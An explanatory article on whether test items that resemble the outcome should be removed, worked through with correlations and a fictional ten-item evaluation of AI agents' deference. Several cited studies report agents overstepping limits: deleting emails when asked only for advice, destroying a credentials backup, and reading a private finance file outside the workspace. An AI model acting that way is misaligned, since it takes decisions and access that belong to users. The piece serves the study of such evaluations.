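# Removing test items that resemble the outcome: inflated prediction against lost content

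## Test items that resemble the outcome they should predict

Item–criterion overlap is the resemblance between a test's questions and the outcome the test should predict. Employers, clinicians and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use tests to forecast behaviour, and a question that comes close to asking about the outcome itself will usually forecast it well. Test developers disagree about whether to keep such questions. Some delete them, arguing that they make the test look more predictive than it is. Others object that deleting them removes part of what the test was meant to measure.

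### Items, criteria and constructs

An item is one question, task or scenario in a test. On a depression questionnaire, it may be a question about sleep. In an evaluation of an AI agent (a language model that can act through tools such as a mailbox or a command line), it is more often a task for the agent to carry out. The criterion is the outcome or behaviour that the score should predict. Predictive validity is how well the scores predict the criterion. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is 0 when the two have no linear relation. Petersen, in the textbook chapter *Validity*, gives the example of using children's first-grade achievement test scores to predict their academic outcomes five years later. The correlation is informative only if the test and criterion are separate measurements, because a high correlation is expected when one largely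 duplicates the other.

The *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test should measure. Nobody observes a construct directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics as an example. Users care about a language model's ability to do mathematics, which is different from its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers).

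Most constructs have several parts, or facets. Depression includes sadness, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, lack of energy, changes in weight or appetite, and suicidal thoughts. A depression test with no item on sleep has what Petersen calls a gap, and one that also measures impulsivity has an intrusion. Content coverage is the extent to which the items represent all the facets, and poor coverage is usually called construct underrepresentation. *Problem of item overlap between the psychopathy screening device and attention deficit* (2000), a short paper on a psychopathy scale for children, states that items should be both representative of the construct and specific to it. A test author who deletes items to make a test more specific can easily leave it unrepresentative of the construct.

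AI developers have few tests with predictive validity, so they have a practical reason to want more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world, and some error-prone models have scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. A test that correlated strongly with behaviour in use would be valuable, provided the correlation was not an artefact of how the items were written.

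### An evaluation with ten items

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks her agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. While preparing a list of suggestions, the agent archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for advice.

Suppose a company wants to know before release how often its agents will exceed their permissions. The criterion is the share of tasks in which an agent does so during its first months of use, as auditors count them from the logs. The construct is deference, meaning an agent's tendency to leave the user's decisions to the user. The company splits deference into five facets and writes two items for each.

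| Facet | What the two items put before the agent | Resemblance to the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding access limits | A job in one folder while a forbidden folder stands open; a request for advice on files that the agent is able to delete | Close |
| Using credentials not granted | A password in a configuration file; a colleague's login still active in the browser | Close |
| Asking before acting | An ambiguous instruction; a purchase larger than usual | Loose |
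| Reporting its own errors | A file that the agent has overwritten by mistake; a wrong figure in its own earlier summary | Loose |
| Stopping when told | A stop order halfway through a job; a stop order one step before the end | Loose |

Scorers count failures, so a high total means little deference. If the test works, agents with higher totals also tend to have higher figures from the auditors. The four access and credential items differ from the others because each lets the agent do exactly what the auditors will later count.

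The evaluation is fictional, but AuthorizationBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, consists largely of tasks like those four. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions are unauthorised. Taking an unauthorised action counts as overstepping even if it causes no harm. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. How often a configuration finished its tasks did not correlate with how often it overstepped, so a developer would have learned very little about overstepping from a plain test of competence.

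The asking facet looks less like the criterion but still seems to carry information about it. In the same runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Across the 24 configurations, agents that consulted more often also tended to overstep less (r = −0.57). *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should ask before acting, found that models ask less often when they act than their own judgments suggest they should. This suggests that the format of the asking items matters, because a question about whether the agent would check with the user measures something different from a task in which it has the chance to check.

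### Four kinds of resemblance

An item that resembles the criterion may share its wording, its source, the exact fact it records, or the kind of behaviour it concerns.

Shared wording or answer format is the most superficial of these. Two questionnaires with the same phrases and the same five-point scale will correlate somewhat because people have habitual ways of responding to both. Agents can pick up on wording too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the user casually asks for a cleanup of a directory with five files, two of which are trash and one a backup of credentials. Three of the four agents destroyed the backup. The paper also notes that writing the permitted scope into the prompt, the obvious way to build such a test, changes what the test measures, because the agent then only has to match its actions to the declared text and no longer has to infer a boundary.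 If the company's items and its customers' prompts both contained such declarations, scores and logs would agree partly because both depend on text matching. That agreement would not show what the agent does when somebody just tells it to tidy up.

A shared source or context can produce agreement between questions that have no words in common. A supervisor who likes an employee, for example, may rate that employee as both helpful and productive. *Surveying for "artifacts"* (Podsakoff, Whiting and colleagues, 2013) examined separately how far a common rater, common items and a common measurement context bias the relation between organisational citizenship behaviour (roughly, help and effort beyond the job description) and performance evaluations. The correlation of −0.57 from AuthorizationBench also has a shared context, because consultation and overstepping were measured in the same runs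 in the same sandbox, a closed test environment. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged both when a task was complete and whether the agent had overstepped. A human annotator agreed with it on 97% of the overstepping labels in a sample of 100 runs, which removes most of the worry about the judge but not about the setting. The simulated user refuses every proposal that goes beyond the authorisation, so asking tends to prevent overstepping by design, whereas a real user who is tired of confirmation requests might approve such a proposal.

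A restatement is an item that reports the same fact as the criterion. Petersen mentions a comparison between people's own reports of their involvement with the courts and the court records. This is a sensible way to check whether people report accurately, but it would not show that the reports predict anything, because the reports and the records describe the same events. The company would have a restatement if it asked customers whether an agent had overstepped during the same months that the auditors cover.

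The access and credential items, by contrast, are behavioural samples, because they elicit the same kind of behaviour as the outcome on another occasion. The forecast can fail, since an agent that opens a forbidden folder in the test may later leave a customer's folders alone, or the other way round.

A test can be nearly identical to the outcome it should predict and still fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to look for misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour category and a model release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The predictor is nearly a copy of the criterion, because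 both measure the same kind of behaviour and share a source, the graders. Yet for one category in GPT-5.4, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. On average, the predictions were also no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. A good part of the high correlation may come from the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are persistently much more common than others.

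Petersen uses the term criterion contamination for *artificial* commonality between a measure and its criterion. Shared phrases, a shared grader or one incident reported in both can raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to the construct. Inflation is the part of the correlation that comes from these sources, and its maximum size can be calculated. A behavioural sample may involve no inflation if the same degree of deference underlies the agent's behaviour in the test and in use.

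### Remove the items, or keep them?

The argument for removing the four access and credential items is that they record nearly the same thing as the criterion, so they will correlate with it whether or not the test measures deference. The correlation therefore can't show whether the test measures deference.

The argument for keeping the four items is that deference means, above all, staying within the access and credentials the user has granted. Without those items, the test would measure something else under the old name.

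Removal depends on the premise that the agreement between items and criterion comes from something other than deference. For a restatement that is plainly true, and for a shared grader it is at least partly true. For a behavioural sample somebody has to show it. AuthorizationBench offers one example of how it could be true. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning effort, often went on exploring its environment when it should have finished the job. Asked for a quarterly target figure that was in its workspace, it searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file. A habit of rummaging like this would raise an agent's failures on the access items and its count in the auditors' logs alike, and it need not have anything to do with whether the agent stops when told. The correlation would be real and useful, but it would be a correlation about rummaging. (Even if the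 premise holds, the last step of the argument is quick. A company can leave the four items out of its estimate of predictive validity and still keep them in the test.)

The argument for keeping the items holds only if the company defined deference before it looked at the criterion. If access and credentials are "central" only because the auditors count breaches of access, the argument is circular. The facets must also be reasonably separate, because otherwise the six remaining items could stand in for the four. Some evidence suggests they are not. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios, found that models which do well on one aligned behaviour tend to do well on others, and suggests a general factor like the *g* of intelligence research. If deference works like that, six items may rank agents much as ten would. The correlation of −0.57 between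 asking and overstepping is evidence for separate facets, since it leaves about two thirds of the variation in overstepping unexplained, but 24 configurations of only four models are weak evidence for either view.

Both premises can be true of the same item. An access item can be central to deference and also share a grader with the criterion. Deleting it then reduces the test's coverage of deference, while keeping it unchanged leaves the test's measured predictive power somewhat inflated.

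How much either drawback matters depends on whether the company wants the test to forecast an outcome or to explain it. Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Alternative metaphors for validity*, report that their best forecast of attitudes to gun control used just two items, on voting for liberal and for conservative candidates. Those items could be enough for a pollster, but they explain very little about why people hold those attitudes.

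## How shared content raises a correlation

### Two tests with items in common

Two tests that share items will correlate even if neither measures anything. For example, two ten-item tests could be made from sixteen items, with four items appearing in both. The answers to the sixteen items are unrelated to one another and vary equally from person to person, and a person's score on each test is the sum of their answers to its items.

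The correlation between two scores is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. A standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which measures spread, and the variance of a sum of unrelated items is just the sum of the items' variances. If each item has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 10. The items that belong to only one test add nothing to the covariance. Each of the four shared items adds its own variance, 1, so the covariance is 4 and the correlation is

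4 / √(10 × 10) = 0.40

This correlation could arise even if the sixteen items were coin tosses, because no construct produced any of it. Many correlations in the social sciences are smaller, as Trafimow, Hyman and Kostyk complain in *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales* (2023).

For tests of other lengths, the correlation is the number of shared items divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. *Degree of correlation between overlapping datasets* gives the same rule in squared form, multiplying the fraction of each test's items that are shared, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When one test is a subset of the other, the squared correlation is the fraction of the longer test that the shorter one contains. A short form with five items from a twenty-item test would therefore correlate 0.50 with the full test when both are scored from the same answers, even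 if the items were unrelated to each other.

The shared fractions can differ. Spearman (1904) imagined two people whose incomes correlate at 0.20 because a fifth of each comes from a common source, and added that the shares are usually unequal. If the common source accounted for a fifth of the variance in one income and four fifths in the other, the rule would give a correlation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40.

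Some well-known tests use the same item on more than one scale. Hathaway and McKinley, who built the clinical scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) around 1940, chose items by comparing psychiatric patients with other people, and they let one item count on the scales for several diagnoses. Nichols grants that this may be desirable, because distress, worry and impaired thinking can belong to more than one disorder. But it lowers discriminant validity, the ability of a test to tell its own construct from others.

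Shared items raise the correlation between two tests less when the items are already related. Suppose that every item in two ten-item tests correlates 0.20 with every other. With no items in common, the tests correlate 0.71, as any two equivalent tests of that length and consistency would. With four items in common, they correlate 0.83. This increase is much smaller than the 0.40 for the coin tosses, because the two tests already had in common most of what the shared items measure.

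### Near-copies and the German count of 1980

Questionnaires can also share content without sharing exact items. A widely used scale of grit contains "I am a hard worker", and a scale of conscientiousness contains "I work hard". People do not always answer such pairs the same way. Revelle and Garner cite reliabilities of 0.6 to 0.8 for single items, where reliability is the consistency of a measurement when repeated. If the four shared items in the first example were instead near-copies that correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, the two tests would correlate between 0.24 and 0.32.

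In *Itemüberlappung zwischen Persönlichkeitsfragebogen als Problem für Validitätseinschätzungen* (roughly, "item overlap between personality questionnaires as a problem for estimates of validity"), Angleitner and Löhr (1980) systematically counted the equivalent items in 16 German inventories with about 1,800 items in all. They reported that most personality inventories overlap, and that correlations between the scales are therefore too high to serve as measures of construct validity, meaning evidence that a scale measures the construct it is named after. In their view, asking about equivalent content twice is a repeated measurement, so agreement between the answers reflects reliability, not validity.

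That distinction is sound. Trafimow and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately silly "personal profile" scale, which asks for the number of digits in a person's street address, the number of letters in their surname and their birth month. The scale is reliable because people would give nearly the same answers a month later. Two questionnaires that both contained it would agree very well, but that agreement would not show that either one measured a trait.

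Angleitner and Löhr also suggested ways to compute corrected validity coefficients. The example of related items above shows a very simple correction. Each shared item adds its full variance of 1 to the covariance, while two different items from the same pool would add only 0.20. Replacing 1 with 0.20 for each of the four shared items brings the correlation back from 0.83 to 0.71. For near-copies, 0.20 would replace their observed correlation instead of 1.

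Any such correction assumes that the extra agreement is not evidence about the traits. That is obviously right for the personal profile. It is less clear for grit and conscientiousness, because working hard may be a real part of both, in which case the correction removes some true similarity along with the repetition. Angleitner and Löhr seem to have been aware of this difficulty. They noted that it was still largely unclear how the content of items relates to traits, and they blamed the poor validity of personality scales on this. Until somebody settles which content belongs to which trait, we can measure the overlap by counting equivalent items, but we don't know how much of it to subtract.

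Counting equivalent content also does not capture similarities of form. In *It's What You Ask and How You Ask It* (1986), Angleitner, John and Löhr argue that the quality of a personality item depends on its form as well as its content. They open with joke items, such as "The sight of blood no longer excites me", which readers recognise at once as questionnaire items despite their absurd content. Two items can share this kind of phrasing but ask about different things.

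### From item correlations to the correlation of the whole test

When a company compares agents' scores on a deference test with a count from the logs, the two measures share no items, so the rule for shared items does not apply directly. A slightly more general formula applies, and it requires only each item's correlation with the criterion, here the log count, and the correlations among the items.

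Let the test have k items. Rescale each item, and the criterion, to a variance of 1, so that covariances and correlations are the same thing. The covariance of the total score with the criterion is then the sum of the k item–criterion correlations. The variance of the total score has two parts. The items' own variances add up to k. Each item also covaries with each of the k − 1 others, which makes k(k − 1) terms, and if r̄ is the mean correlation between items, these add up to k(k − 1)r̄. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the total gives

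test–criterion correlation = (sum of item–criterion correlations) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

The numerator grows when items predict the criterion better. The denominator grows when items resemble each other, so for given item–criterion correlations a more repetitive test predicts less well. Revelle and Garner work this out for four tests of four items each, in which every item correlates 0.20 with the criterion. When the mean correlation between items is 0.40, the test correlates 0.27 with the criterion. When the mean is 0.10, the items duplicate less of each other's information, so the test correlates 0.35 with the criterion, even though coefficient alpha, the usual index of how consistent a test's items are with one another, drops from 0.73 to 0.31.

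Adding items does not always improve prediction. Trafimow and colleagues start with one item that correlates 0.5 with the criterion, then add items that correlate only 0.1. Each addition makes the total a worse predictor, because the weak items add more to the spread of the scores than to their agreement with the criterion.

They also give a version of the formula, from a 1973 textbook by Guilford and Fruchter, for items that have not been rescaled. In this version, each item counts in proportion to its standard deviation. This matters for an evaluation in which scorers count failures. An item that half of the agents fail has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one that only 5% fail has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the first has more than twice the weight of the second in the total. If the items that resemble the criterion are ones that agents often fail, they can dominate the score even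 if nobody intended that.

### The ten items with numbers

To apply the formula to the fictional deference evaluation, suppose the mean correlation between items is 0.20. The six items on asking, reporting and stopping each correlate 0.15 with the auditors' figure. The four items on access and credentials, which closely resemble what the auditors count, each correlate 0.40. These ten correlations add up to 6 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.40 = 2.5, and the variance of the total score is 10 + 90 × 0.20 = 28. The full test therefore correlates 2.5/√28 = 0.47 with the auditors' figure.

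| Items in the test | Sum of item–criterion correlations | Variance of the total score | Correlation with the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.5 | 28 | 0.47 |
| Six, after deleting the four access and credential items | 0.9 | 12 | 0.26 |
| Six, after deleting four items at random (average) | 1.5 | 12 | 0.43 |
| The four access and credential items alone | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.63 |

Deleting the four items nearly halves the correlation, from 0.47 to 0.26. Someone who already suspected those items would probably take this as proof that they had inflated the correlation.

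The bottom row shows a problem with judging the test by its correlation alone. The four access items predict the criterion better without the other six, so a developer who keeps them to improve prediction has the same reason to delete everything else. The problem is clearer when the items are weighted separately, as Trafimow and colleagues recommend, instead of added up. The best possible weights in this example would reach a correlation of 0.64, barely more than the four items reach alone, and would give each of the other six a small negative weight. With those weights, ignoring a stop order would lower an agent's failure score.

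### Why compare with a random deletion?

The correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.26 for two reasons. The four removed items predicted the outcome unusually well, and cutting a test from ten items to six usually weakens its prediction, whichever items are removed.

Deleting four items at random shows the effect of shortening alone. The ten items have an average correlation of 0.25 with the criterion, so the correlations of six randomly chosen items add up to 1.5 on average, and the shortened test correlates 1.5/√12 = 0.43 with the criterion. Shortening therefore accounts for about 0.04 of the total fall of 0.21, and the choice of these four items accounts for the other 0.17. Anyone who compares the shortened test only with the full one will attribute all 0.21 to the overlap.

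The difference is modest in this example because the items correlate with one another, so the remaining items carry some of the information in the removed ones. If the items were unrelated and of equal quality, cutting ten to six would lower the correlation by 23%, compared with 8% here. Shortening a test therefore lowers its correlation more when its content is varied, and a critic who ignores this will find the most "inflation" in the tests with the most varied content.

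Alternatively, four new items on asking, reporting or stopping could restore the test's original length. If they were like the six remaining items, the ten together would correlate 0.28 with the criterion. Adding more such items would never raise the correlation above 0.34, because each would mostly repeat what the test already contained. So shortening the test can't be the main reason the correlation fell.

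The random baseline can show whether the access and credential items affect the correlation more than ordinary items do, but not why. There are 210 ways to delete four items from ten, and the resulting correlations run from 0.26 to 0.55. Deleting the access and credential items gives the lowest correlation, but this is not a significance test for inflation, because removing the four best predictors must give the lowest value whatever made them the best.

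### One fall, different causes

Each access or credential item correlates 0.40 with the criterion, while each other item correlates 0.15. The 0.25 difference could have at least two different causes.

Suppose first that the surplus comes entirely from a shared source. For example, the company might grade both the access items and the customers' logs with one model that tends to misclassify long, busy sessions as breaches of permission. Agents that work in long sessions would then be marked down in both. If a second team independently records the criterion with an equally reliable method that lacks this error, the surplus disappears. All ten items then correlate 0.15 with the new criterion, and the full test correlates 1.5/√28 = 0.28, so the inflation was 0.47 − 0.28 = 0.19.

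Suppose instead that the surplus comes from a facet of deference that drives the behaviour. Agents differ in how far they respect limits on access, and this difference shows both in the test and in how they handle customers' folders. The second team would then find the same pattern as the first, and the full test would still correlate 0.47 with the criterion.

Deleting the four items gives 0.26 in both cases, because it removes the items along with whatever made them predictive. Deletion cannot identify a mixed case either. If half the surplus came from the grader and half from the facet, the full test would correlate 0.38 with the independent criterion, and deletion would again give 0.26.

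Correlations among the four items would not show whether a grader's quirk affects them all. Such a quirk would probably make the items correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest of the test, but so would a common facet, since items about access are likely to correlate simply because they share a topic.

The new criterion has to be as reliable as the old one because random error also lowers correlations. According to a formula Spearman published in 1904, the observed correlation is the error-free correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the auditors' figure had a reliability of 0.80 and the independent record only 0.50, the full test's correlation would drop from 0.47 to 0.37 even if the original correlation was not inflated. A company that replaced careful auditing with a few customer complaints could easily mistake this drop for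 the removal of inflation.

A correlation that remains when researchers use an independent criterion can still have more than one explanation. For example, it would also stay at 0.47 if it came from the rummaging habit that Zhang and colleagues observed. Researchers can use the independent criterion to tell a real pattern in behaviour from an artefact of recording, but not to identify the pattern.

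Single items may well carry stable content of this kind. In data reported by Revelle and Garner, people answered 57 items of the Eysenck Personality Inventory twice, several weeks apart. The two answers to an item correlated 0.76 on average, but an item shared only about 34% of its variance with the other items, so much of what was stable in an item was specific to it. Revelle and Garner consider this specific part meaningful and useful for prediction. It may be, but people saw the same wording both times, so part of the stability could come from a consistent reaction to a phrase.

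Even if the whole surplus is false, deleting the four items lowers the test's correlation with the independent criterion from 0.28 to 0.26. Their observed correlations are inflated in that case, but they still predict as well as ordinary items. Deletion would improve the forecast only if each of the four had a true correlation with the criterion below about 0.12, which would make them worse predictors than the other six.

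## What a measure loses when items are removed

After the company deletes the access and credential items, the remaining six still predict the auditors' figure to some extent, but they may no longer measure deference. This is a question of content validity, the degree to which a test's content matches the construct its scores are supposed to describe.

### Two demands on content

A test has good content validity if its items are representative of the construct and specific to it, the two requirements mentioned earlier for the psychopathy scale. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick calls them representativeness and relevance.

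A test can easily cover all of deference or exclude everything else, but doing both is harder. A company could cover every part of deference by including any task that involves a user's permission, but many of those tasks would also depend on the agent's competence or its knowledge of computer security. A single task about a stop order would certainly test deference, but it would leave most of deference out.

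The two demands often conflict when an item overlaps with the criterion. In one item, an agent comes across a password in a configuration file. The item covers a central part of deference, because an agent that uses the password makes a decision that belongs to the user. But it also resembles what the auditors count, and a critic may suspect that it measures something else, such as whether the agent knows what a password is for. Deleting the item answers the critic but makes the test less representative. The dispute over psychopathy scales for children involves the same problem, because impulsive behaviour can be part of both psychopathy and attention deficit disorder.

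An item can resemble the outcome and still be relevant, because relevance depends on how the item relates to the construct. If the construct drives the outcome, an item may well be close to both. Even the line between item and outcome can be arbitrary. Mõttus (2016), in *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*, imagines that extraversion shows in how often people go to parties and leads to more one-night stands. He remarks that a researcher could just as well treat the one-night stands as an indicator of the trait and the parties as the outcome.

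### Messick's two threats

Messick describes two major threats to construct validity: construct underrepresentation, where a test is too narrow, and construct-irrelevant variance, where it is too broad. In the second case, scores differ reliably from person to person for reasons outside the construct, such as another construct or a habit of guessing. He holds that every assessment has both problems to some extent.

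Irrelevant variance can push scores down or up. People who know the history but read the language poorly get low scores on a history exam written in difficult prose. A reading test can be too easy for people who already know the passage. Evaluations of AI agents can be too easy in the same sense. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint on ten popular agent benchmarks, which reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one of them. The access items in the deference test share this weakness. An agent that never starts the job never opens the forbidden folder, so it would get a perfect score on those items for a reason unrelated to deference.

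Whether variance is irrelevant depends partly on how the score is used. Messick counts the reading demands of a subject test as valid if the only aim is to predict a criterion that also requires reading. They become a fault when someone interprets the score as knowledge of the subject. The rummaging that Zhang and colleagues observed in Gemini 3.8 Flash can be treated the same way. It is irrelevant to deference, but a company that only wants to predict overstepping has no reason to remove it from the test.

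Whether an item is irrelevant also depends on how the construct is defined. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant in a test of what the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics calls mathematical power, which includes both knowledge and communication. Messick calls the issue "tricky and contentious" and says that it depends on how convincing the evidence and arguments are that a source of variance belongs to the construct. By that standard, a critic who calls the access items irrelevant has to argue either that respecting access limits is not part of deference or that something other than deference determines how agents respond to the items.

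### When items are interchangeable

How much a test loses when items are deleted depends on how the construct relates to the items. In a reflective model, one underlying attribute causes all the answers, much as the temperature of a room causes the readings of several thermometers. Removing two of five thermometers makes the measurement less precise, but the remaining three still measure temperature. The items are exchangeable in principle, a property Spearman called the indifference of the indicator.

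Under this model, deleting items costs mainly reliability. For k items with a mean correlation of r̄, coefficient alpha (for rescaled items) is

alpha = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The ten deference items correlate with each other at 0.20 on average, which gives an alpha of 0.71, while the remaining six have an alpha of 0.60. Adding four items of the same quality would bring alpha back to 0.71, whichever facet they came from. Mõttus recommends replacing deleted items to restore the lost reliability. Long questionnaires make this easy. The Revised NEO Personality Inventory, a common questionnaire for five broad traits, has 48 items per trait, so researchers can draw several sets of 10 to 20 items and check whether a correlation holds in all of them.

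In a formative model, the score is a composite defined by its parts. Mõttus uses the example of socioeconomic status as a sum of education, income, occupation and quality of housing. He doubts that any single attribute makes people graduate from good schools, earn high salaries and live in expensive homes. More plausibly, education helps people get the job, and the job pays for the house. If a researcher drops income from this composite, the score measures only education, occupation and housing. Adding three questions about schooling might make the score more reliable, but it would still leave out income.

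Researchers can check whether a reflective model is plausible by looking at how each item correlates with an outcome. If the items relate to the outcome only through the underlying attribute, these correlations should be proportional to the items' loadings, which are their correlations with the attribute. In an example from Mõttus, conscientiousness correlates 0.25 with income, and the item "I am self-disciplined" has a loading of 0.50. The item should then correlate at most 0.125 with income, and a clearly higher correlation suggests that something specific to the item contributes. He also cites a study of Britons aged 60 to 90 by Gale and colleagues, in which more extraverted people were less frail. Two items, about being active and being lively, accounted for the whole association, so it would be misleading to conclude that extraversion as such protects people from frailty.

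The deference items fail this check. If one attribute caused all ten, and each pair correlated 0.20, every item would have a loading of √0.20 = 0.45, and all ten should correlate equally with the auditors' figure. But the four access and credential items correlate 0.40 with it, and the other six correlate 0.15. Some of what links the four items to the outcome is therefore absent from the other six.

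Suppose this surplus comes from a real difference in how far agents respect access limits, and not from the grading. Under a reflective model, deference is whatever all ten items have in common, so the surplus still lies outside it. Under a formative model, respecting access limits is part of deference by definition, so the test ought to measure the surplus. Two researchers who agree on every correlation in the example could therefore disagree about whether deletion improved or damaged the test.

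Unequal correlations with an outcome do not rule out a common cause. *Beware of Indirect Effects* (Baumert, Schmitt and Blum, 2016) gives a fictitious case in which extraversion makes people both sociable and dominant. Sociability helps them find a partner, and dominance endangers the relationship. The two facets then correlate with marriage in opposite directions, although one trait causes both. Something similar could happen with agents. A general tendency to defer might make an agent both ask more often and stay out of forbidden folders, but asking prevents a breach only if the user says no. The asking items would then correlate less with overstepping than the folder items, even though both have the same cause.

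Baumert and colleagues want researchers to define a trait independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, and then to manipulate it. This is difficult in psychology but easier for AI developers, who can retrain an agent. If training an agent to ask more often also made it leave other people's passwords alone, that would be some evidence for a common cause, though the training might have taught it two habits at once.

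### People on a train

Mõttus argues that a composite such as socioeconomic status results from its parts, so any correlation it has with health or income should be attributed to them. van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Composites Can Be Causal Too*, reply with an example about a train. The numbers of men and women on board determine the total number of people, which affects how long a passenger takes to find an empty seat. Once we know the total, knowing the number of women doesn't help us predict the wait any further, so it seems reasonable to call the total the cause.

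The example depends on one more man making up for one fewer woman, which leaves the wait unchanged because each person takes one seat. Van Bork and colleagues point out that this fails for other outcomes, such as the number of high heels on the train. To predict that, we need the number of women even if we already know the total number of passengers. A composite can therefore act as a cause of one outcome but not another.

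Asendorpf (2016), in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, objects to treating broad traits as causes, although he finds them useful for description and prediction. Adding items together often improves prediction, but the total mixes and hides the mechanisms that produce the outcome. He describes a 1959 study by Lasky and colleagues that tried to predict which psychiatric patients would relapse after leaving hospital. The best predictor was the thickness of a patient's records, ahead of the diagnosis and the staff's judgment. Thickness reflects how long and complicated a patient's problems have been, but it does not show what they are or how to treat them.

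Mõttus also mentions evidence that raising family income alone can weaken the link between socioeconomic status and children's mental health. This gives only limited support to explaining the link by the parts of socioeconomic status rather than the composite, because raising a family's income also raises its composite score. A better test would compare the effect of more income with that of more education, where each raises the composite score by the same amount. If the parts matter only through the composite, the two effects should be equal.

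The parts of most psychological composites are probably less alike than passengers are. Van Bork and colleagues agree that researchers must show that a composite carries the effect, and add that its definition must not depend on the outcome. Weighting all parts equally would meet this condition, but choosing the weights that best predict the outcome would not.

Because the deference test weights its items equally, the company can check whether overstepping is related only to the total score or also to which items an agent fails. With the correlations assumed above, agents that fail more of the access and credential items have higher overstepping figures from the auditors even when their total scores are the same. The partial correlation, which holds the total constant, is about 0.49. Access failures are related to overstepping as the number of women on the train is related to the number of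 high heels, so the company should not claim that low deference in general causes agents to overstep.

The composite can still be useful even if no single thing in the agent corresponds to it. Customers may want an agent that asks, reports its errors, stops when told and stays within its permissions, and the composite scores all of that together. The total might also be a cause of some other outcome. For instance, customers' decisions to cancel the service could depend on how often the agent ignored their wishes in any way.

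### Counting the facets that remain

If the five facets define deference, the company can count what it loses by deleting items. *Unified validity and threats* recommends using a test outline, a plan of the test's content, to find missing parts of a construct. The table applies this to the deference test and adds the failures of two imaginary agents.

| Facet | Items before deletion | Items after deletion | Failures of agent A | Failures of agent B |
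|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding access limits | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Using credentials not granted | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Asking before acting | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reporting its own errors | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stopping when told | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The test covers five facets before deletion and three afterwards. On the full test, both agents fail four items. On the shortened test, agent B still fails four, but agent A fails none and appears perfectly deferential, even though it opened the forbidden folder and used a colleague's login.

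Deleting items at random would seldom do this much damage. Of the 210 ways to delete four items from ten, 80 leave at least one item in every facet, 120 empty one facet, and only 10 empty two. Deleting items because they overlap with the criterion does more damage because items from the same facet tend to resemble each other, so if one looks like the criterion, the other probably does too.

The remaining six items measure something like general cooperativeness, meaning whether the agent consults the user, admits mistakes and obeys a stop order. None of them measures what an agent does with access it should not use. They carry some indirect information about this because all the items correlate. The six-item score correlates 0.55 with the score on the four deleted items, so it accounts for only about 30% of the differences between agents on access and credentials.

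A more common check, correlating the short test with the full one, makes the short test look much better. The six-item score correlates 0.92 with the full ten-item score, but this doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same thing, because both scores contain the same six answers, which raises the correlation.

*The Rasch Model as a Construct Validation Tool* quotes Messick's view that a test's content should be as broad as the construct people invoke when they interpret its score. The company can meet this requirement by restoring the missing content or by giving the score a narrower name, such as "cooperativeness". The narrower name would be accurate, but the company would have no measure of how agents treat access limits, even though it built the test to measure that.

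The count depends on how the company divides the construct. If it had treated access limits and credentials as one facet, deleting the same items would have left three of four facets (75%) instead of three of five (60%). The count also gives every facet equal weight and does not account for item quality. It is best used to identify which facets are missing, and the percentage means little by itself.

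To find gaps in a test, researchers need a list of content that they did not derive from it, because even precise scores on the existing questions do not measure what is missing. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

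### Ratings of items and their blind spot

Test authors often ask judges whether items fit the construct. In *Content Validation Guidelines* (2019), Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues distinguish two things these judges can assess. Definitional correspondence is how well the items match the definition of their construct. Definitional distinctiveness is how much better they match that definition than those of related constructs.

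In a method that Anderson and Gerbing introduced in 1991, judges receive several definitions and sort each item under the one that fits best. If N is the number of judges, n_c the number who choose the intended construct, and n_o the highest number who choose any one other construct, the two indices are

proportion of substantive agreement = n_c / N

substantive-validity coefficient = (n_c − n_o) / N

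Suppose 20 judges sort the password item. Fifteen choose deference, four choose security awareness and one chooses competence. The agreement is 15/20 = 0.75 and the coefficient is (15 − 4)/20 = 0.55.

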